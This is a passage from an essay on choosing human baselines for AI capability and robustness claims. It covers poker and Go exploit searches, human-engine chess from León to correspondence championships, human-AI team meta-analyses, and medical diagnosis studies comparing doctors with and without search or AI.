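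A mathematical proof can sometimes give a bound without checking every state. Moravčík and colleagues proved one for the method behind DeepStack, their no-limit program. The bound depends on how accurately the program estimates the value of future positions and how long it calculates. But to play at normal speed, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, so the proof doesn't apply to the program that actually plays.

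### What a failed search can show

When a game is too large to calculate a program's exploitability exactly, researchers can search for an approximate best response to the program. The average winnings of that strategy give only a lower bound on exploitability, so a search that finds no winning strategy doesn't establish an upper bound.

One of Lisý and Bowling's own tests shows that a search for a program's weaknesses can miss large ones. They built a program that distinguished every hand but was designed around only a few bet sizes. Local best response, limited to those sizes, lost to it by 536 mbb per hand, while an exact best response with the same choices won by 90 mbb per hand. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won by 2,403 mbb per hand. A tester who had run only the first search might have concluded that the program was very hard to beat.

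DeepStack has had no such second test. It beat a group of 33 professionals by 492 mbb per hand over 44,852 hands, and local best response lost to it by more than 350 mbb per hand. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that DeepStack may be much less exploitable than earlier programs, or that finding its weaknesses may require a search that looks further ahead. DeepStack resisted an attack that had beaten its predecessors, but the attack was not designed for it.

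Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules of local best response with a neural network that learns to beat a fixed opponent, so that their method would work in other games. In small games where they knew the exact answer, it usually found at least 95% of the possible gain. But it won only 1,259 mbb per hand against a reconstruction of Slumbot, less than a third of the 4,020 that local best response had won from the original, so the more general method was worse at finding this program's weaknesses, at least with the settings they used.

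Their Go experiments produced an even more misleading first result. They trained an opponent against each of two versions of AlphaZero, and the opponents won about 20% and 40% of their games. The version that lost only about 20% looked safer, although it was the weaker player and won just 23% of its games against the other version. The team then started training against copies that barely searched and gradually increased the search, which raised the opponents' win rate to about 90%. The first round of training had missed most of the games an opponent could win against the same two programs.

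## Chess players with engines

Local best response recalculated its odds at every decision, which a poker player could not do unaided. Some chess competitions let people use a computer for that kind of work during the game. A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves, and top players have competed with help from engines since 1998. Their games are a long record of what people can do with live tools, but most were played against other people who also had engines.

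### From León to the freestyle tournaments

Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalled noticing that computers are good at the parts of chess that people are bad at, and vice versa, and wondering how well the two would play as partners. In June 1998, a year after his loss to Deep Blue, he tried this "advanced chess" in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov of Bulgaria. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* describes six games with 60 minutes per player in each. The players could look up past games in a database in games three and four, and used engines without the database in the other four.

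Kasparov and Topalov's match with engines ended 3–3. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. He said the results differed because the engines caught both players' tactical mistakes, which cancelled out his advantage in calculation. Six games can't prove that, but it makes sense that a tool would give more help to the player who was weaker at what the tool does.

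Kasparov then won a five-minute playoff, which was too fast for either man to use his computer. Polhill (1998), in the Independent's *Chess* column, called the match "an utterly futile exercise" and thought the playoff was the only decent chess in it. The León organisers kept the format until 2002. Viswanathan Anand won the next three events and Vladimir Kramnik the last, according to ChessBase's *A hand for Topalov* (2003).

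In 2005 the website Playchess.com held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that about 50 teams played in the qualifier, and that grandmasters and prominent computer teams joined for the main stage. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won as team ZackS. Cramton had a US rating of 1685 and Stephen one just under 1400, about 1,000 points below some of the grandmasters. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reports that they won the final 2½–1½ against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had the help of a strong colleague and computers.

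The two amateurs explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary computers. For each move, they usually picked up to three candidates, based on their own experience or on agreement between the engines. Each man then analysed different lines, and they compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz, whose tendencies they knew well.

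They had also used engines to prepare. Before the third game of the final, Stephen had tested one opening in hundreds of engine games. He chose a move order that he thought would lead Dobrov into it, and on move 16 he pushed a pawn where players usually retreated a bishop, an idea he had found in a correspondence game a few months earlier. ZackS won that game and drew the next to win the match.

Kasparov concluded that a "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong human who used a machine less well. The amateurs' account fits his conclusion, but the tournament was not designed to test it. The final lasted only four games, the teams had different computers and preparation, and Kasparov identified the better process only after the amateurs had won.

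Their win over Dobrov is also weak evidence of how they would have done against an engine alone. A team can lose because its human overrules the engine's good move, so a team that beats other teams may have won only because of their humans' mistakes. Better evidence from 2005 concerns Hydra, a chess supercomputer. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two Hydra machines, with 16 and 32 processors, were eliminated in the main stage. According to Kasparov, Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

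*Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (ChessBase, 2007) reports that Mission Control, a 32-processor machine playing on its own, finished first among 112 entrants in a 2007 qualifier. It came sixth in the ten-player final, which the chess programmer Vasik Rajlich and his wife Iweta, an international master, won together (Nickel, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, 2007). So the best human-engine teams were probably still ahead of a powerful computer playing alone in 2007, but most teams were not.

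### Nakamura and Rybka against Stockfish

In each of two matches in California in 2014, a grandmaster with an engine played a stronger engine that had no human help. The organisers, Tyson Mao and Jesse Levinson, wanted to know whether a person could make up the difference between the two engines. In both matches, the stronger engine was Stockfish and the grandmaster used an old version of Rybka, the engine Rajlich had written.

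Daniel Naroditsky played first and described his match in *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?* Stockfish was rated 3290 and Rybka about 3050. Stockfish had no library of prepared openings, so Naroditsky expected to do well early in the game. He lost the first three games and drew the fourth. He wrote that Rybka had undervalued a key pawn move in the first game and missed Stockfish's attack on his king, which he had seen coming.

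Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, played four games against Stockfish on 23 August 2014. He used the engine Rybka in the first two, drawing one and losing the other. Klein reported in *Stockfish Outlasts "Rybkamura"* that Rybka was rated about 200 points lower than Stockfish and ran on a 2008 MacBook, while Stockfish ran on an eight-core Mac Pro. Nakamura played the last two games without Rybka, but he had White and Stockfish started a pawn down. He again drew one and lost one, so Stockfish won the match 3–1.

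The ratings give a rough idea of how Rybka might have done alone. Under the Elo system, a player rated *d* points below the opponent expects this share of the points, counting a draw as half:

*expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(d/400))*

A player rated 240 points below its opponent has an expected score of 0.20 points a game, or 0.80 over Naroditsky's four games. For a gap of 200 points, the expected score is 0.24 a game, or 0.48 over Nakamura's two assisted games. Rybka alone should therefore have scored about 1.3 points out of six, while the two grandmasters scored one point with its help.

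Six games are far too few to show that the grandmasters made Rybka worse. The ratings also probably understate the gap between the engines, since Rybka ran on the slower computer. To measure what the grandmasters added, the organisers would have needed to run Rybka alone on the same MacBook against the same Stockfish, and nobody reported doing so. The games do suggest that a top player with a weaker engine could not overcome a stronger engine when each side had 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move.

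Nakamura's loss with Rybka also shows how a tool can mislead its user. He had kept the position closed for more than 100 moves, and Klein thought he might be trying to exploit the 50-move rule. The rule lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, so an engine may weaken its own position to avoid a draw. But on move 115 Nakamura pushed a pawn himself because Rybka's analysis suggested that Stockfish was about to gain an advantage. The push left holes around his king, and he lost on move 147.

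Neither grandmaster prepared as the Go researchers had, by training a program against a frozen copy of the opponent or studying games in which such a program had won. Klein's *GM Nakamura Tries to Prove He is No Stockfish* recounts that Mao had hoped Nakamura could "break the machine" because of an old game in which he kept the position closed and played 271 moves in three minutes. That was a general way of playing against computers rather than an attack on a weakness that software had found in Stockfish. The matches therefore tested Stockfish's capability more than its robustness.

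### Correspondence chess

Correspondence players make their moves from home over months or years. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) lets them use engines, databases and almost anything else publicly available. In its 32nd world championship final, each player had 50 days for every ten moves.

The winner, Jon Edwards, described the experience in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). His tools included databases of millions of games, records of other people's engine analysis, and tablebases, which give the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. He won two games and drew 14. One win resulted from a clerical error and the other, apparently, from an opponent dropping out.

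Edwards is convinced that he once contributed a lot more. In an earlier game, he reached a position where a specialist book recommended castling. Engines rated the result highly because White was a pawn up, but Black could block the position and draw. Edwards instead found a rook move that led to a winning endgame. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a move that at first seemed to lose a piece. He called the move human inspired and computer confirmed.

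Edwards says that engines based on neural networks have since changed everything. His most ambitious attempt to win in the final was against Sergey Osipov. He planned to make Black advance one pawn, step by step, until White could break through on the other side of the board. He needed 37 moves to get the pawn to one square. He thought he could force it further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, so Osipov could have claimed a draw. Edwards tried another way, and they drew on move 119.

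The table shows how wins disappeared from the championship finals. The counts are from CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, except the last row, which is from ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025).

| Final | Years | Draws | Games | Draw rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | 49 | 132 | 37.1% |
| 15th | 1996–2002 | 43 | 120 | 35.8% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 71 | 105 | 67.6% |
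| 25th | 2009–2013 | 90 | 120 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 127 | 136 | 93.4% |
| 31st | 2019–2022 | 121 | 136 | 89.0% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 119 | 136 | 87.5% |
| 33rd | 2022–2025 | 126 | 136 | 92.6% |

Even these figures overstate how often one player outplayed another. In the 32nd final, the player who came last lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Without his games, 116 out of 120 were draws, according to *32nd iccf wc statistics*. Someone in the forum thread *USA's Jon Edwards is 32nd World Correspondence Chess Champion* checked a couple of that player's losses with Stockfish and found that the final positions were even, so he had probably stopped playing for reasons other than a losing position. All ten wins in the 33rd final occurred because former champion Aleksandr Dronov died during the event. The other 126 games were all draws, and ten players shared the title.

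### Does the human still add anything?

Correspondence players have argued that they do much more than copy an engine. Wolff Morrow, a former US correspondence champion, said in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018) that someone who copied the engine's moves could reach a decent rating but not the top. He had used the same computer since 2008. He listed the possible moves by type of piece, made the engine examine ideas it had passed over, and looked for openings that his opponents had never had to defend properly.

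Nastasio went further and called the centaur, a human and an engine playing as one side, the strongest chess player on the planet. Morrow was sure that AlphaZero would not beat him in a correspondence game where he could use engines. He also doubted that engines like Leela, which was new then, could catch up with the knowledge in correspondence databases. Five years later, Edwards named Leela as one of the engines that had changed the game. Morrow was more accurate about draws, which he expected would soon make correspondence chess obsolete.

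Sceptics think the human is now mostly a source of mistakes. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a thread on a forum for chess programmers, Peter Berger wrote that, apart from deaths and clerical errors, the human is always to blame for a loss. People try unusual openings, don't give the computer enough time, or lose interest. Others in the thread examined a recent loss by the highest-rated active player and found that Stockfish rejected one of the losing moves within a second. Earlier in the discussion, another poster joked that the draws were unsurprising because 17 copies of Stockfish were playing.

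The draws don't show who is right. Most experts have long believed that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) quotes the first world champion, Wilhelm Steinitz, saying so in the 19th century, when 75% of the games in his own title match had a winner. If this belief is correct, two very strong sides will nearly always draw, whether their strength comes from the engine or from the player directing it.

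Championship results may not show whether players improve on their engines. Suppose an engine alone makes a losing mistake in 4% of its games, and a player directing it makes one in only 2%. Assume that opponents always exploit these mistakes and that both sides almost never make one in the same game. When two such players meet, about 4% of their games have a winner and 96% are draws. The draw rate would be the same if the engine alone made a losing mistake in 2% of games and the players added nothing.

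To tell the two cases apart, someone would have to play assisted players against the same engine alone. In the first case, the player would win 4% of the games and lose 2%. Over *n* games, the average margin would be 0.02 per game with a standard error of about √(0.06 ÷ *n*). An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that margin at the usual 95% confidence level would need:

*n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.06 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,200 games*

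That is about as many correspondence games as are played in nearly nine championship finals. Fewer would be enough if the games started from positions where one side was already in difficulty, because small mistakes would then decide more of them. The opponents should play each position twice, switching sides the second time, so that neither gets an advantage from it.

Both sides would also need the same computer, engine, databases and total computing time. Otherwise, the experiment might only measure which side had better hardware. A third group of beginners, who could use the engine however they liked, would help separate the effect of chess knowledge from that of patience in running the software. If the beginners did as well as Edwards, his chess skill might not have contributed to his results, though his extra effort would still matter.

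This experiment would test capability. A robustness test would instead let the players choose the opening and spend months looking for a position that a frozen copy of the engine misjudges. One such position could let them win game after game, as the ring did in Go. Organisers should therefore assign the starting positions in a capability test but not in a robustness test.

### People and AI in other kinds of work

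Outside chess, researchers have often measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 such experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. To put the 370 resulting comparisons on a common scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation of individual scores.

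On average, people working with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides an important difference. When people were better than the AI, combining them improved on both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, with a *g* of −0.54. One study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss used the same setup for several tasks:

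| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. The bird-watchers could tell when the AI was probably wrong, while the people reading hotel reviews often rejected good advice. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations. Telling people how confident the AI was or explaining its answer made no significant difference.

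The type of task mattered too. Combining people and AI hurt performance when they had to choose from fixed options (*g* = −0.27) but appeared to help when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). With only 34 comparisons, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

Chess also involves choosing from fixed options, and engines are far better at it than people, so the meta-analysis suggests that a human would make an engine worse, as Berger thinks. Correspondence players may be an exception because they can spend days checking whether they are right to overrule the engine. Most of the experiments gave people no such opportunity. Only three experiments divided a task between the AI and people in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than either alone, but again the difference could be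 due to chance.

The results varied widely between experiments, and many participants were crowdworkers or students rather than the best people in their fields. The experiments also predate the models of the past three years. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, there are probably more tasks where adding a person makes the results worse.

Given the meta-analysis, people with tools may not be the strongest opponents for testing a superhuman claim, so testers should also run the tool alone. None of these experiments required people to search for inputs that would make the AI fail, so they do not measure how well people with tools can attack a system.

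### A moving baseline

In 2005, a developer whose program beat teams of humans and engines would have learned something about how it compared with people. Today the engine chooses nearly all of a team's moves, so the same result would mostly show how the program compares with Stockfish. The result would also change whenever someone released a better engine.

If the rules let the human use any tool, no program could convincingly pass a test of whether it is superhuman, however strong it was. The human could run a copy of the program, play the moves it recommended and score about half the points. A copy sets the same limit on Tseng and colleagues' measure of training cost.

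This is a good objection to an open-ended test, but a developer can avoid it by specifying the tools. For example, the developer could claim that the program beats correspondence champions who use any engine released before 2024, with the same computer and time. The developer should also report how the program does against that engine alone. If the program scores 60% against both the engine alone and the champion with the engine, the champion has made no measurable difference, and the claim is about engines.

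The developer should still report results against unaided people. Otherwise, a steadily improving system might never be called superhuman, because people's tools would keep improving too. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins quotes Kasparov's later view that people and machines were serious rivals at chess for only a few years, after which machines would be better for the rest of history. That is true of people without engines, regardless of the results in correspondence chess.

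The moving baseline is a problem only for capability claims. A weakness counts against a robustness claim whether a person or an engine found it, as with Pelrine's wins.

### Katja Grace's argument

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, applied the moving baseline to the worry that AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps on their own, will become far more capable than people. She argued that agents should be compared with people who have the best tools of the time, including AI that does not pursue goals itself. For example, an agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist with an image generator in late 2022. She argued that if people keep getting tools with the same abilities as agents, agents may never gain an overwhelming advantage at important tasks,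 though she accepted that they might.

Correspondence chess gives this argument some support. An engine that recommends moves is the kind of tool Grace had in mind, and players who use one can compete with other very strong engines. But they need an engine of about the same strength. Nakamura had an older one on a slower computer and could not make up the difference. Grace's argument therefore depends on people having tools nearly as good as the agents they face.

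The time people have also matters. A correspondence player can spend five days on a move that an engine could choose in seconds. In automated stock trading, where programs react in less than a hundredth of a second, a person approving each trade would be far too slow. Other important decisions, such as whom to hire or how to design a product, can wait for a person to check the AI's advice. Grace's argument is stronger for these, provided the person's check does not make the result worse, as it did with the hotel reviews.

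The writer Gwern Branwen's earlier essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) gives a reason to expect the gap to grow. Branwen argued that people would turn tools into agents because agents can act without waiting for instructions and can learn to choose what to calculate next. Cramton and Stephen won in 2005 largely by choosing which lines their engines examined. If software becomes better at that choice too, a person who insists on making it will weaken the software's play.

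A player who always copies the engine's moves can avoid this disadvantage and get the same results as the engine. That would keep the performance gap small, as Grace suggested, but the player would no longer be deciding anything. Equal scores are not enough if the aim is to keep people in control of powerful AI, because a player who copies every move would also copy a bad one.

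## Diagnosis: doctors with and without search

Like chess organisers, developers of medical AI have to decide whether the people they compare their system with may use a computer. These comparisons test only capability, since nobody is trying to make the system fail. In 2025 Microsoft and Google each published a test based on difficult cases from the same medical journal. Microsoft's doctors had to rely on what they knew, while Google tested its doctors both with and without help.

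### Microsoft's test

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) turned 304 case reports from the New England Journal of Medicine into an interactive test. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full report answers, but reveals a finding only when asked for it. If the report doesn't mention a test, the model makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test doesn't lead to the diagnosis.

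Another language model grades each diagnosis from one to five by comparing it with the published one. A four or five counts as correct and means the patient's treatment would be largely the same. Microsoft's doctors also graded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with the model on five of them. In four of those, they thought the model's grade was too strict.

Twenty-one doctors from the US and UK took the test. They had a median of 12 years' experience, and all were generalists, 17 of them in primary care. They worked only on the 56 newest cases, which the developers had set aside, and spent about 12 minutes on each. On average, they got 19.9% right, and the best got 41%.

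Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost, and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered $3,431 of care including a brain scan, and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and made the correct diagnosis for $795.

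Running on o3, MAI-DxO solved 79.9% of all 304 cases at an average cost of $2,396, less than the $2,963 the doctors spent. It reached 85.5% when it combined the answers of several panels, at an average cost of $7,184. The doctors saw only 56 of the cases, but the system's lead does not depend on the others. On those 56, a single panel with no spending limit got 83.9% right, 64 points more than the doctors did.

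### The ban on looking things up

The doctors could not use search engines, language models or other online sources. Nori and colleagues barred these because the cases are published online, where a doctor might have found the answer, and because some search engines show AI-written summaries that could give hints. They also wanted to measure the doctors' own ability, not the quality of whatever AI the doctors could find. Microsoft's announcement, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), adds that the doctors had no colleagues or textbooks to consult, and calls this "a fair comparison to raw human performance".

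Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) reply in *AI vs doctors*, a post on a BMJ blog, that Microsoft had taken the core resources of modern medical practice away from the doctors. They also object that 21 generalists are too few to represent human ability and that the cases came from a journal that picks them for being unusual.

They are right about the resources if the claim concerns medical practice. The kind of doctor seems to matter more than the number. More generalists would be unlikely to close a 64-point gap when the best of 21 got 41%, but specialists might have done much better. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that a generalist would often refer such patients to a specialist, and they ask whether AI should be compared with a whole hospital team instead. Yet they call the system's performance "superhuman" in a heading. King and Nori also write that AI can exceed "any individual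 physician" across many aspects of clinical reasoning, which a test without specialists can't support.

For a tougher baseline, Microsoft could also have graded the expert physicians' answers in the journal's own reports. In each report, an expert reasons from the patient's history and early test results to a diagnosis.

The test also used unusual cases, a problem that letting doctors search would not solve. As Nori and colleagues note, none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the test could not measure how often the system diagnoses a serious disease that a patient doesn't have.

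Their worry about leaked answers is reasonable, but it justifies only part of the ban. A standard textbook would not give away the answer to a case, and neither would a colleague who had never read the report. Testers can also use unpublished cases. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) included six that researchers have deliberately kept out of public view. Unpublished cases would also help keep answers from leaking to the AI, since its training data may include the published reports. Microsoft reduced that risk by using recent cases for its hidden set, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended.

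### What search added in Google's study

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE, a Google language model trained further on medical material. The study used 302 cases from the same journal and 20 American internists. Two internists read each case, and each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and other references. The other used AMIE and could also search.

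| | Correct diagnosis in the list | Correct diagnosis listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors unaided | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Doctors with search | 44.5% | 24.3% |
| Doctors with AMIE | 51.8% | 25.2% |
| AMIE alone | 59.1% | 29.2% |

AMIE's lists included the correct diagnosis 25.5 percentage points more often than unaided doctors' lists, but only 14.6 points more often than the lists of doctors who used search. Search therefore seems to remove about 43% of the lead.

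That slightly overstates the effect, because the 33.6% is an average over both groups of lists, and the ones that doctors went on to revise with search were better to begin with. Search added the correct diagnosis to 37 lists and led doctors to drop it from 12, a net gain of 25:

*25 ÷ 302 = 0.083, or 8.3 percentage points*

These lists had started at 36.1%. Measured on them alone, AMIE's lead fell from 23.0 points to 14.7, or by about 36%.

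Search mattered more for the first diagnosis on the list, where AMIE's lead fell 63%, from 13.3 points to 4.9. With about 300 cases, the margin of error on such differences is roughly seven or eight points, perhaps somewhat less because everyone worked on the same cases. The 14.6-point lead on the whole list is therefore real, but the 4.9-point lead on the first diagnosis could be due to chance. A patient who asks for one answer would care about the first diagnosis, while a doctor who wants ideas to investigate would care about the whole list.

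AMIE's lead on the whole list of diagnoses doesn't seem to come from testing internists on cases outside their specialty, since AMIE still led by 13.8 points on internal medicine cases after the doctors had used search. AMIE was also at a disadvantage, because the doctors saw the images and tables in each report and AMIE received only the main text.

McDuff and colleagues repeated the comparison on a few dozen cases whose text did not overlap with the model's training data. AMIE's lists included the answer 55.4% of the time, compared with 46.2% for doctors with search. The sample is too small to tell whether AMIE's lead shrank by chance or because the original comparison included reports it had memorised.

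Google's doctors could search freely, even though their cases came from the series that Microsoft feared its doctors would look up. They still missed the diagnosis more than half the time, so few of them could have found the published answers. If some did, the measured accuracy of doctors with search is too high, and AMIE's real lead over them is larger.

### Would Microsoft's result survive?

Google's figures allow a rough estimate of what search would have done for Microsoft's doctors. Since Microsoft accepted only one diagnosis, the closest comparison is with the diagnosis listed first. If search had raised its doctors' accuracy in the same proportion, they would have scored:

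*19.9% × (24.3 ÷ 15.9) ≈ 30%*

A more generous estimate comes from Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*. In their trial, internet search raised one group of doctors from 11.5% to 28.0%:

*19.9% × (28.0 ÷ 11.5) ≈ 48%*

MAI-DxO got 83.9% on the same cases as Microsoft's doctors, so it would still have led by between 35 and 54 points if the doctors had been able to search. It would have been roughly two or three times as accurate as them, instead of four times. These estimates are crude, because the cases and doctors differed and search might also help a doctor decide which tests to order. Still, they show that the ban probably exaggerated the system's lead but didn't create it.

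Later models have probably widened the gap that Google measured. AMIE was built on PaLM 2, a 2023 model. Brodeur and colleagues gave 143 of the journal's cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in 2024. o1-preview's lists included the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time and put it first 52% of the time. The cases and graders differed from Google's, but 78.3% is about 34 points above Google's doctors with search. That is a bigger lead than AMIE had over doctors without search.

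*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases. The models did worst at listing possible diagnoses and better at making the final diagnosis and managing the patient's care. Reasoning models such as Grok 4 scored highest, though developers have since released stronger ones.

### Which humans for which claim

Burden points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that people evaluate a system to predict how it will later perform in use, and warns that a result from artificial conditions may not carry over. The right human baseline therefore depends on what the reader of the claim wants to predict.

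Unaided doctors are the right comparison for a claim about stored knowledge, for example that a model can recognise more diseases than a doctor can remember. Microsoft's test supports such a claim about generalists. It may also predict what happens when a doctor has no time to look anything up.

If the doctors have to rely on memory, the model should too, but some medical systems can search for information. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), AMIE drafted an answer to each of 100 eye cases, searched Google for relevant information, then criticised and revised its draft. Comparing that version of AMIE with doctors who could not search would partly measure the value of Google Search.

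Doctors with their usual tools are the right comparison for a claim about replacing or improving medical practice. Testing whether AMIE could replace a doctor at this task means comparing AMIE alone with doctors who can search, and AMIE led by 14.6 points. Testing whether it improves doctors' work means comparing doctors who have both AMIE and search with doctors who have only search, and the difference was 7.3 points. That figure probably understates AMIE's help, because the lists that doctors revised with AMIE were about five points worse before revision.

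The doctors with AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone. The meta-analysis described earlier found that this usually happens when an AI is better than its user. Google's study is a counterexample to Carvalho and colleagues' claim that people and AI together consistently outperform either alone. McDuff and colleagues think the doctors stuck too closely to their first lists. The study's design may have encouraged this, because the doctors had to write those lists before they saw AMIE's suggestions.

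The usual tools also vary by specialty. For rare genetic diseases, they include Exomiser, which ranks possible diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and genetic data. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* compared it with seven language models on 5,213 published cases. Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases and the best language model did so in 23.6%, even though Exomiser was given only the symptoms and not the genetic data. Chen and colleagues later tested their own model, RaDaR, on the same collection of cases and found that it did better than such programs. Its score of 48.2% can't be compared with Exomiser's 35.5%, because Chen and colleagues counted a case as solved if any of five suggestions was correct. Anyone who claims that an AI improves on specialist practice in this field should test it against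 specialists who can use Exomiser with the genetic data.

### Doctors who already have AI

A hospital deciding whether to buy a new system needs to know what it would add to the AI its doctors already use. The right comparison is doctors with the best AI available. Otherwise, the new system may get credit for improvements an older one could have provided.

Brodeur and colleagues show how much this can matter. They gave o1-preview two sets of cases that earlier studies had given to GPT-4, doctors using GPT-4, and doctors using only conventional resources. The diagnosis set was the six unpublished cases, and the management set tested decisions about what to do next for five patients. The table shows median scores.

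| | Diagnosis | Management |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 74% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | 97% | 89% |

In diagnosis, o1-preview scored 23 points higher than doctors with conventional resources and 21 points higher than doctors with GPT-4, but only five points higher than GPT-4 alone. A hospital that already had GPT-4 might have gained more from helping doctors use it well than from buying o1-preview. In management, however, o1-preview scored more than twice as high as GPT-4, so it had abilities that GPT-4 lacked.

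*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the 2024 trial that produced the doctors' diagnosis scores. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases, and access to GPT-4 made no significant difference to their scores. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?*, many of the doctors with access apparently disagreed with GPT-4's diagnosis or did not take it into account. So, as in chess, measuring what a new system adds requires testing the older AI both on its own and with people using it.

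These results come from very few cases. After statistical adjustment, o1-preview scored 20.2 points higher in diagnosis than doctors with conventional resources (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 40.9). Its lead in management was clearer, at 48.4 points (38.3 to 58.5). But o1-preview took the test later than the doctors did, and different people graded its answers. allenlimd's reply to the study, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, argues that the 55-point gap between the median management scores cannot be clearly attributed to the model.

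As with chess engines, a developer who uses this baseline should name the model and its date. GPT-4 was already outdated when the study appeared in 2026.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that tests of people working with AI should be much more common. They complain that researchers usually treat a problem as solved once an AI working alone beats a human baseline, which encourages developers to build replacements for people. They would keep tests of AI alone for quick screening, use simulated people during design, and bring in real participants before release. They want to change what developers build, but their proposal would also produce the figures that a hospital needs.

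### Clinicians at work in 2026

The trial by Chen and colleagues compared doctors using internet search with doctors using both search and an AI called RaDaR. Seventy-six doctors from neurology, internal medicine and pediatrics completed it, each diagnosing five rare-disease cases from their own field. Without help, the two groups got 11.5% and 13.3% right. The first group then reached 28.0% with search, and the second reached 49.4% with search and RaDaR.

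If Chen and colleagues had compared RaDaR's users only with unaided doctors, they would have reported a gain of about 36 points. Search alone could account for nearly half of that gain. The 21-point difference between the groups is the better estimate of what RaDaR added to ordinary practice.

RaDaR's users were also more confident when they were wrong. They reported high or very high confidence in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the search group. Multiplying by each group's share of wrong answers gives the proportion of all diagnoses that were both wrong and confident:

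- search alone: 72.0% × 27.1% ≈ 20%
- search and RaDaR: 50.6% × 65.9% ≈ 33%

RaDaR therefore reduced the number of errors but increased the number that a doctor might act on without checking. Comparing accuracy alone would not have shown this increase.

Less experienced users may gain more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students each diagnosed three cases. Those with ChatGPT and traditional resources got 77.5% right, compared with 32.4% for those with traditional resources alone. The students with ChatGPT also did better than ChatGPT by itself, so they were not just copying its answers.

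The way an AI presents its advice matters too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that doctors reading medical scans gained 5.0 points from a model's standard answer and 2.5 points from a list of possible diagnoses. Either gain could be due to chance, though the study found a large overall effect of format. A single figure for "doctors with AI" therefore depends on how the advice was presented as well as on the model.

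All these trials used written cases or stored images. Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1, the full version of o1-preview, on the records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department. They compared its diagnoses with those of two experienced physicians at three points in each patient's care.

| | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
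| Examination by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

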